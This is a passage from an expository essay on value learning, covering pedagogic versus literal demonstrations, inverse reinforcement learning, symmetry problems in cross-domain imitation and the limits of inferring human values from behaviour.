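The expert could also make the goal clearer without waiting for a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the most efficient performance of a task isn't always the best lesson. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, slightly more than the 1 from making one of each. But a robot that assumes the person is only maximizing the value of those two items would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

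People do act differently when they are showing someone a goal rather than just pursuing it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid, and others to show a partner which of three goals held the reward. Those who were showing chose a route that ruled out the other goals early on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, against 1.05 for those who were only doing the task. In another experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who were showing went out of their way to step on safe colours, and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm learned the rewards better from the showing participants' routes.

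Ho and colleagues model a teacher who chooses a recording *j* according to how strongly it would lead an observer to the true reward *R*:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the observer's belief in *R* after seeing *j*. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we scale the results so that the probabilities of all the recordings add up to 1. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the clearest recording. Suppose there are two goals, X on the left and Y on the right, and two equally short routes to X. A person who wants X takes each route half the time. A person who wants Y mistakenly takes the inner route to X 4 per cent of the time and the outer route 1 per cent of the time. An observer who thought both goals equally likely would be 93 per cent sure of X after seeing the inner route and 98 per cent sure after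 seeing the outer one, so the teacher should take the outer route. Ho and colleagues say this lets the teacher "break the symmetry" between the routes.

The symmetry that misleads the walker is different, because the observer on the grid already knows which side is left. In a corridor with an exact reflection, a learner that doesn't know which side is left considers the two directions equally likely after every recording, so $P_{\text{obs}}$ is ½ for all of them. The formula then gives every recording the same probability, and even the best teacher can't choose a better one. A teacher can help only by using something that breaks the symmetry, such as the side door.

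Teaching also depends on what the learner expects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example from later in the block-building task, when the only good move for one shape is to put a block at the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that expects ordinary task performance raises the probability it assigns to that shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 0.2, the probability rises only to 1/3, so the robot then builds the wrong shape, and no move by the person could have prevented this. A robot that expects to be taught can infer the first shape, because someone who wanted the other would have put the block on top, which fits only that other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that such reasoning identifies the goal in one step in a class of games where the goals differ enough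 in the actions that suit them.

But it is risky to expect teaching from someone who is only doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this mistake is at least as bad as expecting ordinary performance from someone who is teaching. A robot that expects ordinary performance does as well as possible with a person who is just doing the task, and no worse if the person starts to teach. A robot that expects teaching does no better, and may do worse, if the person isn't teaching. On data from the coloured tiles, the robot that expected ordinary performance did slightly better than the other even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach.

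Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *Communication in Action* (2020) that a demonstration communicates only if both sides understand that the demonstrator means to convey something. The cheetah learned to run by maximising its reward, so a walker that looked for deliberate hints in the cheetah's gait would find only the effects of training.

### From two directions to human values

Franzmeyer and colleagues describe cross-domain imitation as an important step towards value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because it helps to transfer behaviour from people to machines. The argument about the walker carries over in its general form. If two accounts of what people want fit the evidence that a machine uses equally well, the machine needs something else to choose between them. (Behaviour also leaves open how well people are pursuing what they want, a doubt that didn't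 arise for the cheetah.)

People are in some respects easier to learn from than the cheetah was. They share an environment and often a language with the machine, and they can point, so the machine will seldom confuse forward with backward. Many mistakes about values also vary in degree. A robot that passes 40 centimetres from someone who would prefer 50 has made a small mistake, whereas the walker's direction could only be right or completely wrong.

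The walker's case is much easier in other ways. It has two alternatives, and anyone can tell them apart after watching for a second. Two machines with different values might behave identically except in rare situations, so someone who compared ordinary recordings of them couldn't tell them apart.

There may also be no complete answer to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes. If some values can't be compared on one scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, no such function exists, and a learner that is unsure which one a person has is uncertain about the wrong thing. Questions would still be useful, since a person can say which of two actions to take, but it would be harder to justify extending the answers to choices that nobody asked about.

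A machine needs only twenty yes-or-no questions to single out one of a million possible goals, provided that it has the full list and the person can answer each question. Getting the full list is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that both players know the possible rewards and their probabilities, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that the evidence of their time supported just as well as the ones they accepted. If designers overlook possible human values in the same way, the right one may be missing from the machine's list. The machine could then become 99 per cent sure of the best candidate on its list and calculate that, at the walker's stakes, another question is worth no more than 0.02.
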